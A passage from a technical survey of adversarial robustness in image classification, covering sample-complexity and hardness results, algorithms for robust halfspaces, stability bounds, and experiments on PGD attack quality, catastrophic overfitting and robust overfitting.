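For d = 100 million and r = 0.25, the attack on the classifier trained on one example is ten times as large as the score. With 100 examples, the attack and the score are about equal. With 200, the attack leaves about a quarter of the score, and the classifier still classifies nearly every new input correctly under attack.

No other algorithm can do much better. To prove the lower bound, Schmidt and colleagues draw θ* from a standard Gaussian distribution. The attacker takes z, the best estimate of θ* from n examples, subtracts it from every class 1 input and adds it to every class −1 input. Given the training data, both classes then have the same distribution, centred at zero, so every classifier is wrong half the time on average.

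This attack is permitted if no coordinate of z exceeds r in absolute value. Each coordinate has standard deviation √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest coordinate is about √(2 ln d) times that in absolute value. The attack therefore works until n reaches the order of r²√d/ln d, which matches the upper bound up to a logarithm. In the case with d = 100 million, any algorithm that sees four examples has an expected robust error of at least 0.48. The proof holds for any model and any amount of computing time.

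But √d grows slowly. For d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, four examples are enough for almost perfect robust accuracy at r = 0.25, by the same calculation. So the model is proof that robustness can take more data than accuracy, but the gap it predicts at this size is much too small to explain the CIFAR-10 results.

The gap also depends on the distribution of the data. In a second model, each coordinate is 1 or −1 and agrees with the pattern of its class slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, while linear classifiers again need on the order of √d examples, up to logarithms, to be robust at the largest radius they can handle. But rounding each attacked coordinate to the nearer of −1 and 1 undoes any attack with r below 1, so one example is then enough for robustness too. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and Schmidt and colleagues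 found that a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

### Separated classes

The two classes overlap in the Gaussian model. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021) instead assume that some linear classifier withstands every attack of radius r on the whole distribution, and that the data's diameter is at most a constant times its margin. With n examples, the largest-margin classifier then has an ordinary error of order 1/n, whatever the dimension d. But for every learning algorithm and every n, there is such a distribution on which the robust error is at least of order d/n. Ignoring constants, at d = 3,072 these rates give an ordinary error of 1% with about 100 examples and a robust error of 1% with about 300,000.

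The difficulty arises when the classes are only just far enough apart. Few directions are then robust, and only examples close to the margin help to identify them. If the data have a spare margin s beyond r, the robust error falls as

Δ²/(s²n),

where Δ is the diameter, and the dimension no longer matters. With Δ = 2 and s = 0.1, an error of 1% takes on the order of 40,000 examples. Spare margin saves computation too, since it lowers the number of updates that the robust perceptron needs.

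When examples are scarce, a penalty on the weights can help, but the learner has to choose the penalty's norm. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues derive exact high-dimensional formulas for the penalised robust classifier. They find that when data is scarce, the choice of norm matters more as the perturbations grow.

### Learners that leave the class

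A learner is *proper* if it always returns a member of the class of classifiers it is trying to match, and *improper* if it may return something else. Adversarial training of a fixed network is proper, because it only changes the weights. Proper learners can succeed in ordinary learning, because when the class has finite VC dimension, any member that fits enough examples has low error on new data.

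Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, prove that robust learning is different. They construct a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, even when some member has zero robust error. The core of the construction runs as follows:

1. Choose 3m points whose perturbation balls do not overlap, and give them all the label +1.
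2. For every choice of m of these points, create a classifier that answers −1 at one spot inside each chosen point's ball, and +1 everywhere else. No two classifiers share a spot.

Because the spots are not shared, no two inputs can receive all four combinations of labels, so the VC dimension is at most 1. But an attacker can find the spots, so each classifier is vulnerable at exactly m points.

The data are now drawn uniformly from the 2m points where a randomly chosen classifier is safe. After m examples, the learner has seen at most m of these points, all labelled +1. A proper learner has to return a classifier with m vulnerable points, and it can't tell which unseen points are among the 2m. On average, at least m/2 of its vulnerable points are, so its expected robust error is at least 1/4. Combining such classes for every m gives a class on which no number of examples is enough for a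 proper learner. An improper learner could answer +1 on all the balls, which no attack can change.

Montasser and colleagues also give an improper learner that works for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation set, when some member has zero robust error:

1. Take many small subsets of the training data, and for each find a member of the class that withstands every attack on it.
2. List all permitted perturbations of all training examples, and keep one from each group that these classifiers label identically. This leaves a finite list.
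3. Use boosting, which repeatedly gives more weight to the points that are still misclassified, to choose classifiers whose majority vote is correct on the whole list.

The vote withstands every attack on the training set. It also depends on only a few training examples, so it can't overfit the rest by much. Up to logarithms, the number of training examples needed is of order v·v*/ε, where ε is the robust error, v is the VC dimension and v* is the dual VC dimension. For linear classifiers v* is of order v, but in general it can be nearly 2^(v+1). With v = 10 and ε = 0.01, the worst case is about two million examples. The learner is a tool for the proof and would be hard to run, because the number of subsets in step 1 is enormous and finding a robust classifier for even one of them can be intractable.

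Complete failure requires an infinite class, and a network with a million 32-bit weights belongs to a finite one. By the counting bound, adversarial training therefore always works with a large enough training set if the learner can minimise the robust training error exactly. It can still need far more data than an improper method. In the construction, ln N is about 1.9m while the VC dimension stays at 1. Nobody has shown that the classifiers of a real network architecture behave like this, but the theorem is a reason to try rules outside the class, such as majority votes of several networks.

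It is also unclear which simple property of a class determines whether it is robustly learnable. Montasser and colleagues define a robust shattering dimension, which must be finite for robust learning to be possible. Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2024) write in *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* that it is still open whether a finite value is also enough. They study learners that must be computer programs, with no limit on running time. For these learners, a computable version of the dimension must be finite, but that does not guarantee robust learning. They also construct classes that no program can learn robustly, even though a program can learn them in the ordinary sense and they are robustly learnable in principle.

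### Tasks that take too long to learn robustly

Even when a program exists and a moderate number of examples is enough, learning may take exponential time. Bubeck and colleagues prove this for algorithms that make *statistical queries*. Such an algorithm chooses a function of the input and label, with values between 0 and 1, and receives only the function's average over the data distribution, with an error of at most τ. Answering T queries from real data takes roughly T/τ² examples. Bubeck and colleagues say that logistic regression and stochastic gradient descent fit this framework.

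They construct a classification task in d dimensions with three properties:

- A simple linear classifier learns it in polynomial time, without robustness.
- A polynomial number of examples determines a classifier that is robust even to large ℓ2 perturbations.
- Any statistical-query algorithm needs exponentially many queries to find a robust classifier, even for small perturbations and even when τ is exponentially small.

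The task starts from Gaussian noise and a random low-dimensional subspace. Inside the subspace, the two classes are far apart, but many of their moments (averages of powers of the coordinates) match those of a Gaussian, so simple averages are almost no help in finding the subspace. A non-robust learner can avoid this search because the input also contains the label in a form that a small perturbation can erase.

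For adversarial training, the theorem means that a better attack would not help, because a query may use any function of an example, including the gradient at its exact worst perturbation. This difficulty is separate from the PPAD-hardness of min-max problems, which concerns objectives that the algorithm can evaluate directly. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) later removed the restriction to statistical queries by relying on a standard cryptographic assumption. The task in that paper has a robust classifier that tolerates perturbations about as large as the inputs.

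*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives a simpler construction. It starts with any learning problem on n-bit strings that is hard for polynomial-time algorithms, repeats each bit 2k + 1 times, and appends the correct label as the last bit. An ordinary learner can read the label from that bit. But an attacker who can flip k bits can change it, so a robust learner has to solve the original problem. The attacker can't hide the original string, because k flips never change the majority among 2k + 1 copies. Robust learning therefore needs hardly any more examples than the original problem, and all the extra difficulty is computational.

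Both constructions combine a fragile clue that is easy to find with a robust signal that is hard to find. Image data may also contain fragile clues, but it is not known whether the robust signal in images is computationally hard to learn. The fact that people recognise attacked images does not show how hard the skill is to learn from labelled examples.

Gourdeau and colleagues also show that robust learning can be limited by the amount of data needed rather than by computation time. They study monotone conjunctions, which are rules such as "x₂, x₅ and x₉ are all 1", on uniformly random strings of n bits. They show that these conjunctions are robustly learnable from polynomially many examples if the attacker can flip on the order of log n bits, but not if the number of flips grows faster than log n.

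To see why, take two conjunctions of 40 variables each, with no variable in common. A random string satisfies each with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, so a million random examples will almost certainly all be labeled 0, and the learner can't tell which conjunction labeled them. But for about half of all strings, flipping at most 20 bits can satisfy one conjunction without satisfying the other.

This result depends on what counts as robust. Gourdeau and colleagues require the classifier to agree with the true rule on every perturbed string, including strings whose true label has changed. Adversarial training only requires the classifier to give every perturbed input the label of the clean input. Under this second definition, a classifier that always answers 0 has a robust error of 2⁻⁴⁰ here, so the learner's task is trivial.

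### Attackers who run out of time

Computational limits can also protect a classifier. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, start with a classifier that is accurate but vulnerable when the attacker can change a small part of the input. They attach two things to every input:

- a short digital signature, which is easy to check with a public key but hard to forge without the matching private key
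- the public key itself, in an error-correcting code, so that changing the key means changing many bits.

The new classifier checks the signature first and rejects the input if the check fails. Otherwise, it passes the original part of the input to the old classifier. An attacker who alters that part needs a new valid signature. Signatures are short enough that an attacker could find one by trying them all, but this takes more than polynomial time. So the new classifier is about as vulnerable as the old one to an attacker with unlimited time, but a polynomial-time attacker can do almost nothing unless it can break a standard cryptographic assumption. Garg and colleagues also construct a task in which the classifier must always give one of two labels. In that task, the error is close to zero against polynomial-time attackers and about one half against attackers with unlimited time.

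For such a classifier, the worst-case loss Φ is much higher than the loss practical attacks can cause. But the protection comes from the signatures, which ordinary photographs don't carry. Undefended image networks fail against ten steps of PGD, so computational hardness does not protect them. Garg and colleagues also prove a converse: if fast attackers do worse than unlimited ones in this way, some problems in NP must be hard on average. Proving that a real classifier has this kind of protection would therefore also prove that such problems exist, which is a major conjecture in complexity theory.

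### Halfspaces with noisy labels

Linear classifiers, or halfspaces, are the main case in which theorems bound time and data together. An ℓp attack of radius r can lower the score y⟨θ, x⟩ by up to r‖θ‖_q, so robust learning with weights scaled to ‖θ‖_q = 1 is the same as learning with a margin above r. In the worst case, estimating the robust error takes no more data than estimating the ordinary error, and about d/ε² examples are enough to estimate the robust error to within ε for all halfspaces at once. For d = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, that is about 31 million examples, ignoring constants. The time needed to learn depends mainly on the noise in the labels.

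*Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the case without noise, where some halfspace is perfectly robust. The weights that withstand every attack on the training data form a convex set. If the current weights fail at some perturbed input z with label y, every robust weight vector θ satisfies y⟨θ, z⟩ > 0, so each successful attack rules out part of the space. The ellipsoid method encloses the remaining candidates in an ellipsoid and tests its centre next, which guarantees that the ellipsoid's volume shrinks at a steady rate. A learner that instead picks an arbitrary classifier consistent with the attacks so far can need exponentially many rounds. The method works for any perturbation set with an efficient *separation oracle*, a procedure that either confirms that a point is in the set or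 returns a plane that separates it from the set.

**Random noise.** Suppose each label is flipped independently with probability ν < ½. With the usual hinge loss, a flipped label on an example far from the boundary adds a large loss, and a few of them can dominate training. Montasser and colleagues use a convex loss that equals (1 − λ)(1 − s/r) for margins s up to r and λ(1 − s/r) beyond that, with λ close to ν. Correct labels with a large margin then lower the total loss slightly. For an input at distance z > r on the correct side, the average loss depends on z only through the term (ν − λ)z/r, which is zero when λ = ν. Minimising this loss gives a robust error of at most ν + ε at a slightly smaller radius, for any ℓp norm. The running time is polynomial in d, 1/ε, 1/r and 1/(1 − 2ν). The error can't fall below ν, because flipped labels count as errors.

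In the *agnostic* setting, labels can be wrong in any pattern, and the learner aims for a robust error close to OPT, the lowest that any halfspace achieves. Matching OPT exactly is intractable, so Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi allow a slightly smaller radius, (1 − c)r, and an error of (1 + b)OPT + ε in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (2020). They scale the inputs to lie in the unit ℓp ball.

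Their algorithm uses an online learner that makes at most M mistakes on noiseless data. For ℓ2 attacks, M is of order 1/(c²r²). The algorithm repeatedly picks a random training example that the current halfspace gets wrong and passes it to the online learner. If the halfspace's error is above (1 + b)OPT, at least a fraction b/(1 + b) of its mistakes are on examples that the best halfspace gets right, so the algorithm picks one of these useful examples with at least that probability. M + 1 useful picks in a row would exceed the mistake bound, so the algorithm must find a good halfspace before then. At each step, the algorithm also flips a coin to decide whether to stop, and the whole run succeeds with probability at least (b/4)^(M+1).

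The algorithm repeats the run until one succeeds. With b = 0.1 and c = r = 0.5, and taking M as 16, this requires about 10²⁷ runs. The running time is polynomial in d for a fixed radius, but the method is not practical.

Changing from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ attacks increases the running time far more than the number of examples. The number of examples grows by a factor of about ln d, which is 8 for a CIFAR-10 image. For fixed b and c, the running time grows from 2^(O(1/r²)) times a polynomial in d to d^(O(1/r²)). At r = 0.1, with constants set to one, 2^(1/r²) is about 10³⁰, and d^(1/r²) is about 10³⁴⁹ for a CIFAR-10 image.

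Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that proper learners cannot avoid this growth if c is small enough, assuming that no subexponential algorithm can approximate 3SAT beyond a certain constant factor. For ℓ2 attacks, *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019) proves the matching hardness result but leaves open the precise complexity for improper learners.

In practice, people run adversarial training rather than these algorithms. Zou, Frei and Gu (2021) analyse ordinary adversarial training, with the exact attack and gradient descent, under arbitrary noise in *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise*. They avoid the hardness results by assuming that the inputs have a well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian.

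With a convex loss such as cross-entropy, the robust error under ℓ2 attacks is of order √OPT, up to logarithmic factors. A rough calculation explains the square root. If the weights have length s, a mislabelled example typically has a loss of order s, so mislabelled examples add about s·OPT to the average loss. Correctly labelled examples have a substantial loss only if they lie within about 1/s of the boundary, so together they add about 1/s. The sum is smallest at s = 1/√OPT, where it is of order √OPT. A sigmoidal loss levels off for badly misclassified examples, so mislabelled ones add at most about OPT. Zou and colleagues prove that adversarial training with such a loss reaches an error of order OPT, even though the loss is not convex.

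The guarantees are weaker for ℓ∞ attacks. With OPT = 1%, d = 3,072 and constants set to one, the bound for convex losses exceeds 100%, which gives no information, while the bound for the sigmoidal loss is 7.4%. The bound on the number of training steps is also larger. If the inputs have norm at most 1 and the comparison weights have length 1, bringing the convex training loss to within ε of its value at the comparison weights takes at most 16/ε² steps for ℓ2 attacks and 16d/ε² for ℓ∞ attacks. At ε = 0.01 and d = 3,072, these bounds are 160,000 and 490 million steps.

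The table compares the results, with b = c = 0.1 in the rows for Diakonikolas and colleagues.

| Result | Label noise | Attack | Robust error reached | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montasser and colleagues | none | any convex, symmetric set with a separation oracle | ε | polynomial |
| Montasser and colleagues | random flips at rate ν | any ℓp | ν + ε | polynomial |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues | arbitrary | ℓ2 | 1.1·OPT + ε | 2^(O(1/r²)) · poly(d/ε) |
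| Diakonikolas and colleagues | arbitrary | ℓ∞ | 1.1·OPT + ε | d^(O(1/r²)) · poly(1/ε) |
| Zou and colleagues, convex loss | arbitrary, well-behaved inputs | ℓ2 | order √OPT | polynomial |
| Zou and colleagues, sigmoidal loss | arbitrary, well-behaved inputs | ℓ2 | order OPT | polynomial |

### Algorithmic stability

The bounds so far depend on the class of classifiers. Another way to bound the generalisation gap is to study the training algorithm. An algorithm is β-*stable* if replacing one training example changes its expected worst-case loss on any example by at most β. The expected gap is then also at most β, because a training example and a fresh one differ only in whether the algorithm has seen them, and swapping the two changes the expected loss by at most β.

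For stochastic gradient descent, one imagines two runs on training sets that differ in a single example, with the same random order. Suppose that the loss is convex, smooth and G-Lipschitz in the weights, and that the step size η is small. When both runs draw the same example, a gradient step never moves them further apart. When they draw the replaced example, which happens with probability 1/n, the distance grows by at most 2ηG. After T steps, the expected gap is therefore at most

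2ηG²T/n.

Adversarial training breaks the first part of this argument because the worst-case loss has kinks. For example, the loss θδ with |δ| ≤ 1 has worst case |θ|, which has a kink at 0. If two runs are at θ = 0.0001 and θ = −0.0001, their attackers choose opposite perturbations, and a gradient step of size 0.1 moves the runs to −0.0999 and 0.0999. Both runs used the same example, but the distance between them grew from 0.0002 to about 0.2.

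Xing and colleagues (2021) traced the weaker stability of adversarial training to these kinks. For a convex loss without smoothness, a step on a shared example can increase the squared distance by up to 4η²G², and the bound on the gap becomes

2ηG²√T + 4ηG²T/n.

The first term grows with the step size and the number of steps, and more data does not reduce it.

Xiao and colleagues (2022) relate the extra term to the size of the perturbation set. If two runs use different attacks on the same example, their gradients differ by at most L_θδD more than they would under the same attack, where D is the diameter of the perturbation set and L_θδ measures how fast the gradient in θ changes with δ. Each step can then add ηL_θδD to the distance between the runs, which gives a term ηGL_θδDT in the bound. This term is smaller than the √T term only when D is small or the run is short.

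Taking fewer or smaller steps improves stability, but it leaves a larger optimisation error. For a convex loss, the average of the weights along the run has an expected training loss within

B²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2

of the minimum, where B is the distance from the starting point to the best weights. Set G = B = 1 and n = 50,000, and choose η to minimise the sum of this error and the bound on the gap. One pass over the data then gives a total of 0.01 for a smooth loss, at η = 0.002. For a loss with kinks, the total is 0.13, at η = 0.00015. Bringing it down to 0.015 takes about n² updates, or 50,000 passes over the data.

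In the convex case, however, the stability bound overstates how hard robust learning is. During a single pass every example is new, so each step is an unbiased step on the expected worst-case loss. By a classical argument, the expected loss on new data is then within GB/√n (0.0045 here) of the best possible, whether or not the loss has kinks. Stability bounds are useful mainly for training that makes many passes.

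The kinks also cause no extra error if the learner finds the exact minimiser of Φ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖². For a convex loss, this objective is λ-strongly convex, so replacing one example moves its minimiser by at most 2G/(λn). The gap is then at most 2G²/(λn), and the penalty adds at most λB²/2 to the loss. With the best λ, these two bounds sum to 2GB/√n, or 0.009 in the example. So in convex problems the extra term comes from the path gradient descent takes, and a different solver can avoid it.

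These arguments do not apply to neural networks, because their loss is not convex in the weights. Even if the loss is smooth, a step on a shared example can multiply the distance between two runs by 1 + ηM, where η is the step size and M is the smoothness constant. With ηM = 0.01, a thousand steps could magnify a small difference about 21,000 times. Stability proofs for nonconvex losses therefore usually require step sizes that shrink in proportion to 1/t, where t is the step number.

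## What training experiments show about the assumptions

The proofs variously assume a nearly exact attack, a concave attack problem, a smooth loss and short steps. Experiments on real networks can test each assumption, at least in part.

### Does PGD find the worst perturbation?

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around individual test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, each time until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers, both for ordinary networks and for adversarially trained ones, whose final losses were much lower.

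The perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the ball. Along the line segment between two of them, the loss was convex and dropped by a constant factor towards the middle. A concave function never falls below the lower of its endpoint values on a segment, so the loss is not concave in δ for these networks.

The clustering does not prove that PGD found the global maximum. Mądry and colleagues allow for isolated maxima with much higher loss, and random restarts are bad at finding these in high dimensions. A box that spans 99% of the permitted range in each of the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image fills only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the ball. If PGD reached a higher maximum only from starts inside this box, 100,000 restarts would almost certainly miss it.

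The network in the NP-hardness proof, which encodes a logical formula, would produce the same clustering. On that network, PGD climbs from a random start to the nearest corner of the box, which is a random true/false assignment. With 100 variables and 400 clauses, such an assignment typically satisfies about 350 clauses, give or take 7. Even if one assignment satisfied all 400, the restarts would find many distant maxima with similar values, and each restart would have a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of finding that assignment. Trained image networks probably don't have maxima this hard to find, but restarts alone could not rule it out.

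Attacks that search differently from the training attack give a better test. In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with 50-step PGD at r = 0.4. Its robust test error was 8.6% under the training attack, 10.9% under 100-step PGD, 15.2% under AutoPGD, which adapts its step size, and 19.6% under Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. The training attack therefore missed more than half of the errors that Square Attack found. The differences were much smaller on CIFAR-10 at r = 8/255, where a ResNet-18 had an error of 55.0% under the training attack, 57.3% under AutoPGD and 50.6% under Square Attack.

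For small networks, exact verification can show how often PGD misses an attack that exists. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained a network with two convolutional layers on MNIST at r = 0.3 and verified it at r = 0.1 with mixed-integer linear programming, which accounts for every way the ReLU units can switch on and off. The network classified 99.2% of clean test images correctly. Its accuracy was 97.66% under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, but verification showed that only 96.7% of the images were robust. So 2.5% of the test images were classified correctly but vulnerable to attack, and PGD found attacks on about 1.5%. PGD overstated robust accuracy by only about one percentage point, but it missed about two in five of the vulnerable images.

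Wong and colleagues could not verify the network at the radius used for training because the resulting program was too large. The same problem prevented them from verifying networks for data sets larger than MNIST. Exact results are therefore available mainly where the attack problem is easiest.

### Attack quality during training

Whether a theorem about inexact attacks applies depends on how good the attacks are during training. Wang and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 at r = 8/255, using an 8-layer convolutional network and ten-step PGD. Their score, the first-order stationary condition, is zero when an attack cannot be improved to first order. Scores were lowest at epoch 10 and clearly higher at epochs 60 and 100. Late in training, fewer than 30% of the attacks scored below 0.1.

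The average score at that stage was therefore above 0.07. With the constants from the earlier example (L_θδ = 1 and μ = 0.1), the error floor in Wang and colleagues' theorem would be a gradient norm of about 1.2, compared with 0.14 for the score of 0.001 assumed in that example. The actual constants are unknown, and μ may not exist for this network, but the measured scores are far above those at which the theorem would be informative.

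A network that has learned little may give every perturbation a low score, because the score shrinks with the input gradient. The low scores at epoch 10 therefore need not mean that PGD was finding better attacks. Wang and colleagues interpret them as a sign of overfitting to strong attacks. To test this, they used single-step attacks for the first 20 epochs and PGD afterwards. The share of late attacks scoring below 0.1 rose above 35%, and the final network was more robust than one trained on PGD throughout, a benefit that the convergence theorem does not predict.

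The experiments also varied the size of the PGD steps, with the number of steps fixed at 20. Steps of r/2 or r/4 gave the most robust networks and the lowest scores, yet the distributions of the final losses were almost identical across step sizes. This is another reason to be careful with clustered losses, because similar values can hide differences in how well the attacks have converged.

### Catastrophic overfitting

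If PGD does not have to be exact, a single step might be enough. Wong and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 at r = 8/255. The table gives their results under a test attack of 50 PGD steps with 10 restarts.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from zero | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 min |
| The same, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% | 8 min |
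| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 min |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 min |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 min |
| Seven PGD steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 min |

The best single-step version comes within five points of PGD in less than a fifth of the time. On small MNIST networks, exact verification at r = 0.1 showed no meaningful difference between the two kinds of training; 96.8% of images were robust for the single-step network and 96.7% for the PGD network.

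The two rows with 0% show catastrophic overfitting, in which a network that had been reasonably robust loses all its accuracy under PGD within a couple of epochs, even on the training images. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that this happened around epoch 13 in a run with the same type of network. PGD accuracy on test images fell suddenly, while accuracy against the single-step training attack jumped on both training and test images. Training with other weak attacks can cause the same collapse, including a one-step version of DeepFool, an attack that aims for the nearest decision boundary.

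Neither the training loss nor clean accuracy would reveal the problem. Clean accuracy is as high in the collapsed networks as in the robust ones. The collapse also shows the weakness of guarantees that cover only the attack used in training, such as the one Gao and colleagues prove for very wide networks.

Wong and colleagues suggest that the training attacks lack variety. A single step from zero moves each pixel by exactly r up or down, unless its gradient is zero. A step of 2r from any random start also ends at a corner of the ball after clipping, which may explain why the 16/255 version fails. When they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the perturbations tended to lie further inside the ball than those for a robust network, as one would expect if the collapsed network had learned to resist only the corners.

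Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that a random start is not a complete remedy. How it is implemented also matters. Wong and colleagues compared their version on MNIST at r = 0.3 with an older method that used a more restricted start and a step half the size. Over ten runs, the older method averaged 35% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 36 points, because some runs worked and others failed. Their version averaged 86% with a standard deviation of less than one point.

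Researchers still disagree about what causes catastrophic overfitting. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes the early explanation, gradient masking, in which the network's input gradient stops pointing towards damaging perturbations. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a model give a chosen answer. They report that collapsed networks form separate internal pathways and respond to universal triggers that distinguish the classes. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to weight drift that the training loss does not reveal. These accounts may be compatible, since drifting weights could produce a backdoor-like pathway that masks the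 gradient.

The fixes are just as varied:

- Wong and colleagues run a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images at the end of each epoch and stop training when accuracy suddenly drops.
- GradAlign, one of the methods that *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) surveys, penalises differences between the input gradients at the clean and the attacked image.
- N-FGSM, from the same survey, enlarges the perturbations and drops the projection back into the ball.
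- Zhao and colleagues repair collapsed networks by fine-tuning or partly reinitialising them, and discourage unusually large weights during training.

GradAlign has the clearest link to the theory because its penalty pushes the loss towards being linear across the ball, and a single step is optimal for a linear loss. But the method applies this penalty only at the points it samples, so it does not certify that the single-step attack is exact.

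### Is the outer loss smooth?

Φ can have kinks even when the loss itself is smooth, because the worst perturbation can jump when the weights barely change. Liu and colleagues looked for such jumps in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They shifted the trained weights slightly in opposite directions and compared the PGD attacks at the two points. The attacks stayed very similar along a random direction but differed much more along the direction in which the loss curved most, where robust error also rose sharply. The kinks, or at least very rapid changes, therefore seem to matter mainly in a few steep directions. However, PGD only approximates the worst perturbation, so a change in the attack may not reflect a change in the true worst perturbation.

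Liu and colleagues also recorded the size of the stochastic gradient. Over the last 2,000 updates of ordinary training it was almost zero, but in adversarial training it stayed well above zero and grew with r. They interpret this as the weights bouncing around near a minimum. The nonzero gradients do not rule out convergence in the sense of the Moreau envelope theorems, since the gradient of Φ itself can stay large near a kink. Batch noise may also help keep the stochastic gradient above zero, because an adversarially trained network usually still has some loss on many images.

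The pattern reverses at the start of training. With a large r, gradients were smaller in the first 2,000 updates and the weights stayed close to their initial values. Some runs never left this region, and the resulting networks gave every image the same label. Liu and colleagues therefore raise r gradually from zero. On MNIST at r = 0.4, this lowered the error under the training attack from 8.6% to 6.6%, and under Square Attack from 19.6% to 16.8%. The final objective was the same with or without the gradual increase, so the constant-radius runs had missed better weights that gradient training could reach. On CIFAR-10, the same change lowered ResNet-18's error by only about 1.5 points.

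### Sharpness and the step size

The classical descent argument requires the learner's step size η to be small enough for the curvature of the loss. On a quadratic with curvature λ, each gradient step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so the iterates diverge when λ exceeds 2/η, which is 400 for η = 0.005. The largest curvature in any direction is called the *sharpness*. In ordinary full-batch training of neural networks, sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and then oscillates around it, a pattern known as the edge of stability.

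Feng and Paudice found a different pattern in adversarial training. Sharpness again rose at first, but then oscillated with a long downward trend and ended well below 2/η. They observed this in a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer, each with 293,000 to 854,000 weights. The networks learned to classify 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes, using full-batch gradient descent on the squared error. The attacks were single-step, with ℓ∞ radii from 2/255 to 4/255. PGD attacks, ℓ2 attacks and a data set of house numbers gave similar results.

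In a control experiment, small random perturbations of the data replaced the attacks. Sharpness then behaved as in ordinary training, so the decline does not occur simply because the inputs change at every step.

A model with two weights, x and y, suggests how an attacker can lower the sharpness that training reaches. The loss is h((x + δ)y), where the attacker chooses δ with |δ| ≤ r, and h(s) is s²/2 for |s| up to 1 and linear beyond that. Without an attacker, δ is 0 and every point with xy = 0 is a minimum. The sharpness at (0, y) is y², and gradient descent with step size η, from a suitable start, settles where y² is just below 2/η. With an attacker, any nonzero y leaves some loss, because the attacker can make x + δ nonzero. The minima are therefore the points (x, 0), where the sharpness is (|x| + r)². Feng and Paudice prove that, for small η and under mild conditions, training also shrinks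 x to order √η. The final sharpness is therefore at most of order η + r².

Feng and Paudice hold the attacks fixed when they compute sharpness in their network experiments, so low sharpness does not mean that Φ is smooth. For example, the loss θδ has zero curvature in θ for every fixed δ, yet gradient descent can jump back and forth across the kink in Φ. Something similar may happen in their networks. The adversarial loss starts to oscillate when sharpness does, although it keeps falling over longer periods. Once sharpness is well below 2/η, a step should lower the loss under the current attacks, so a rise probably comes from the new attacks that follow the step.

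Liu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since the networks they trained with a larger r ended at sharper minima. The loss function may account for some of the difference. Liu and colleagues used cross-entropy, whose curvature in the network's output nearly vanishes when the network is confident. Ordinary training makes a network confident on almost every training image, which lowers its sharpness, while a large r prevents this. Feng and Paudice used squared error, which has constant curvature in the output. The two studies also differ in batch size, radius and number of images, so only a direct comparison could settle the question.

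Neither study can test the worst-case rates. Fast training on CIFAR-10 is compatible with them, and slow training would contradict an upper bound only if the network met the theorem's assumptions and the constants in the bound were known.

### Robust overfitting

Even an optimiser that kept lowering Φ on the training set might not make the network more robust on new data. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, kept training networks with PGD long after they had reached their best robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at r = 8/255, the robust test error of a wide residual network fell to a minimum of 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, then rose to 51.4% while robust training loss continued to fall. They call this robust overfitting. It differs from catastrophic overfitting, in which the network loses its robustness to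 PGD even on the training images.

The same thing happened on other data sets, as the table shows for ℓ∞ attacks.

| Data set | Radius | Best robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The increase was smaller for ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, from 28.4% to 31.1%, but on ImageNet it was larger, from 63.0% to 94.8%.

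Stopping early is a simple remedy. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, stopped a ResNet-18 when its robust error on these was lowest, and got a test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the best point in the run. When training ran to the end, penalties on the weights and two common kinds of data augmentation gave errors between 48.8% and 55.2%. The only clear improvement came from combining early stopping with 500,000 additional images labelled by an ordinary classifier, which lowered the error to 40.2%. This is consistent with the theorems in which robust learning takes more data than ordinary learning.

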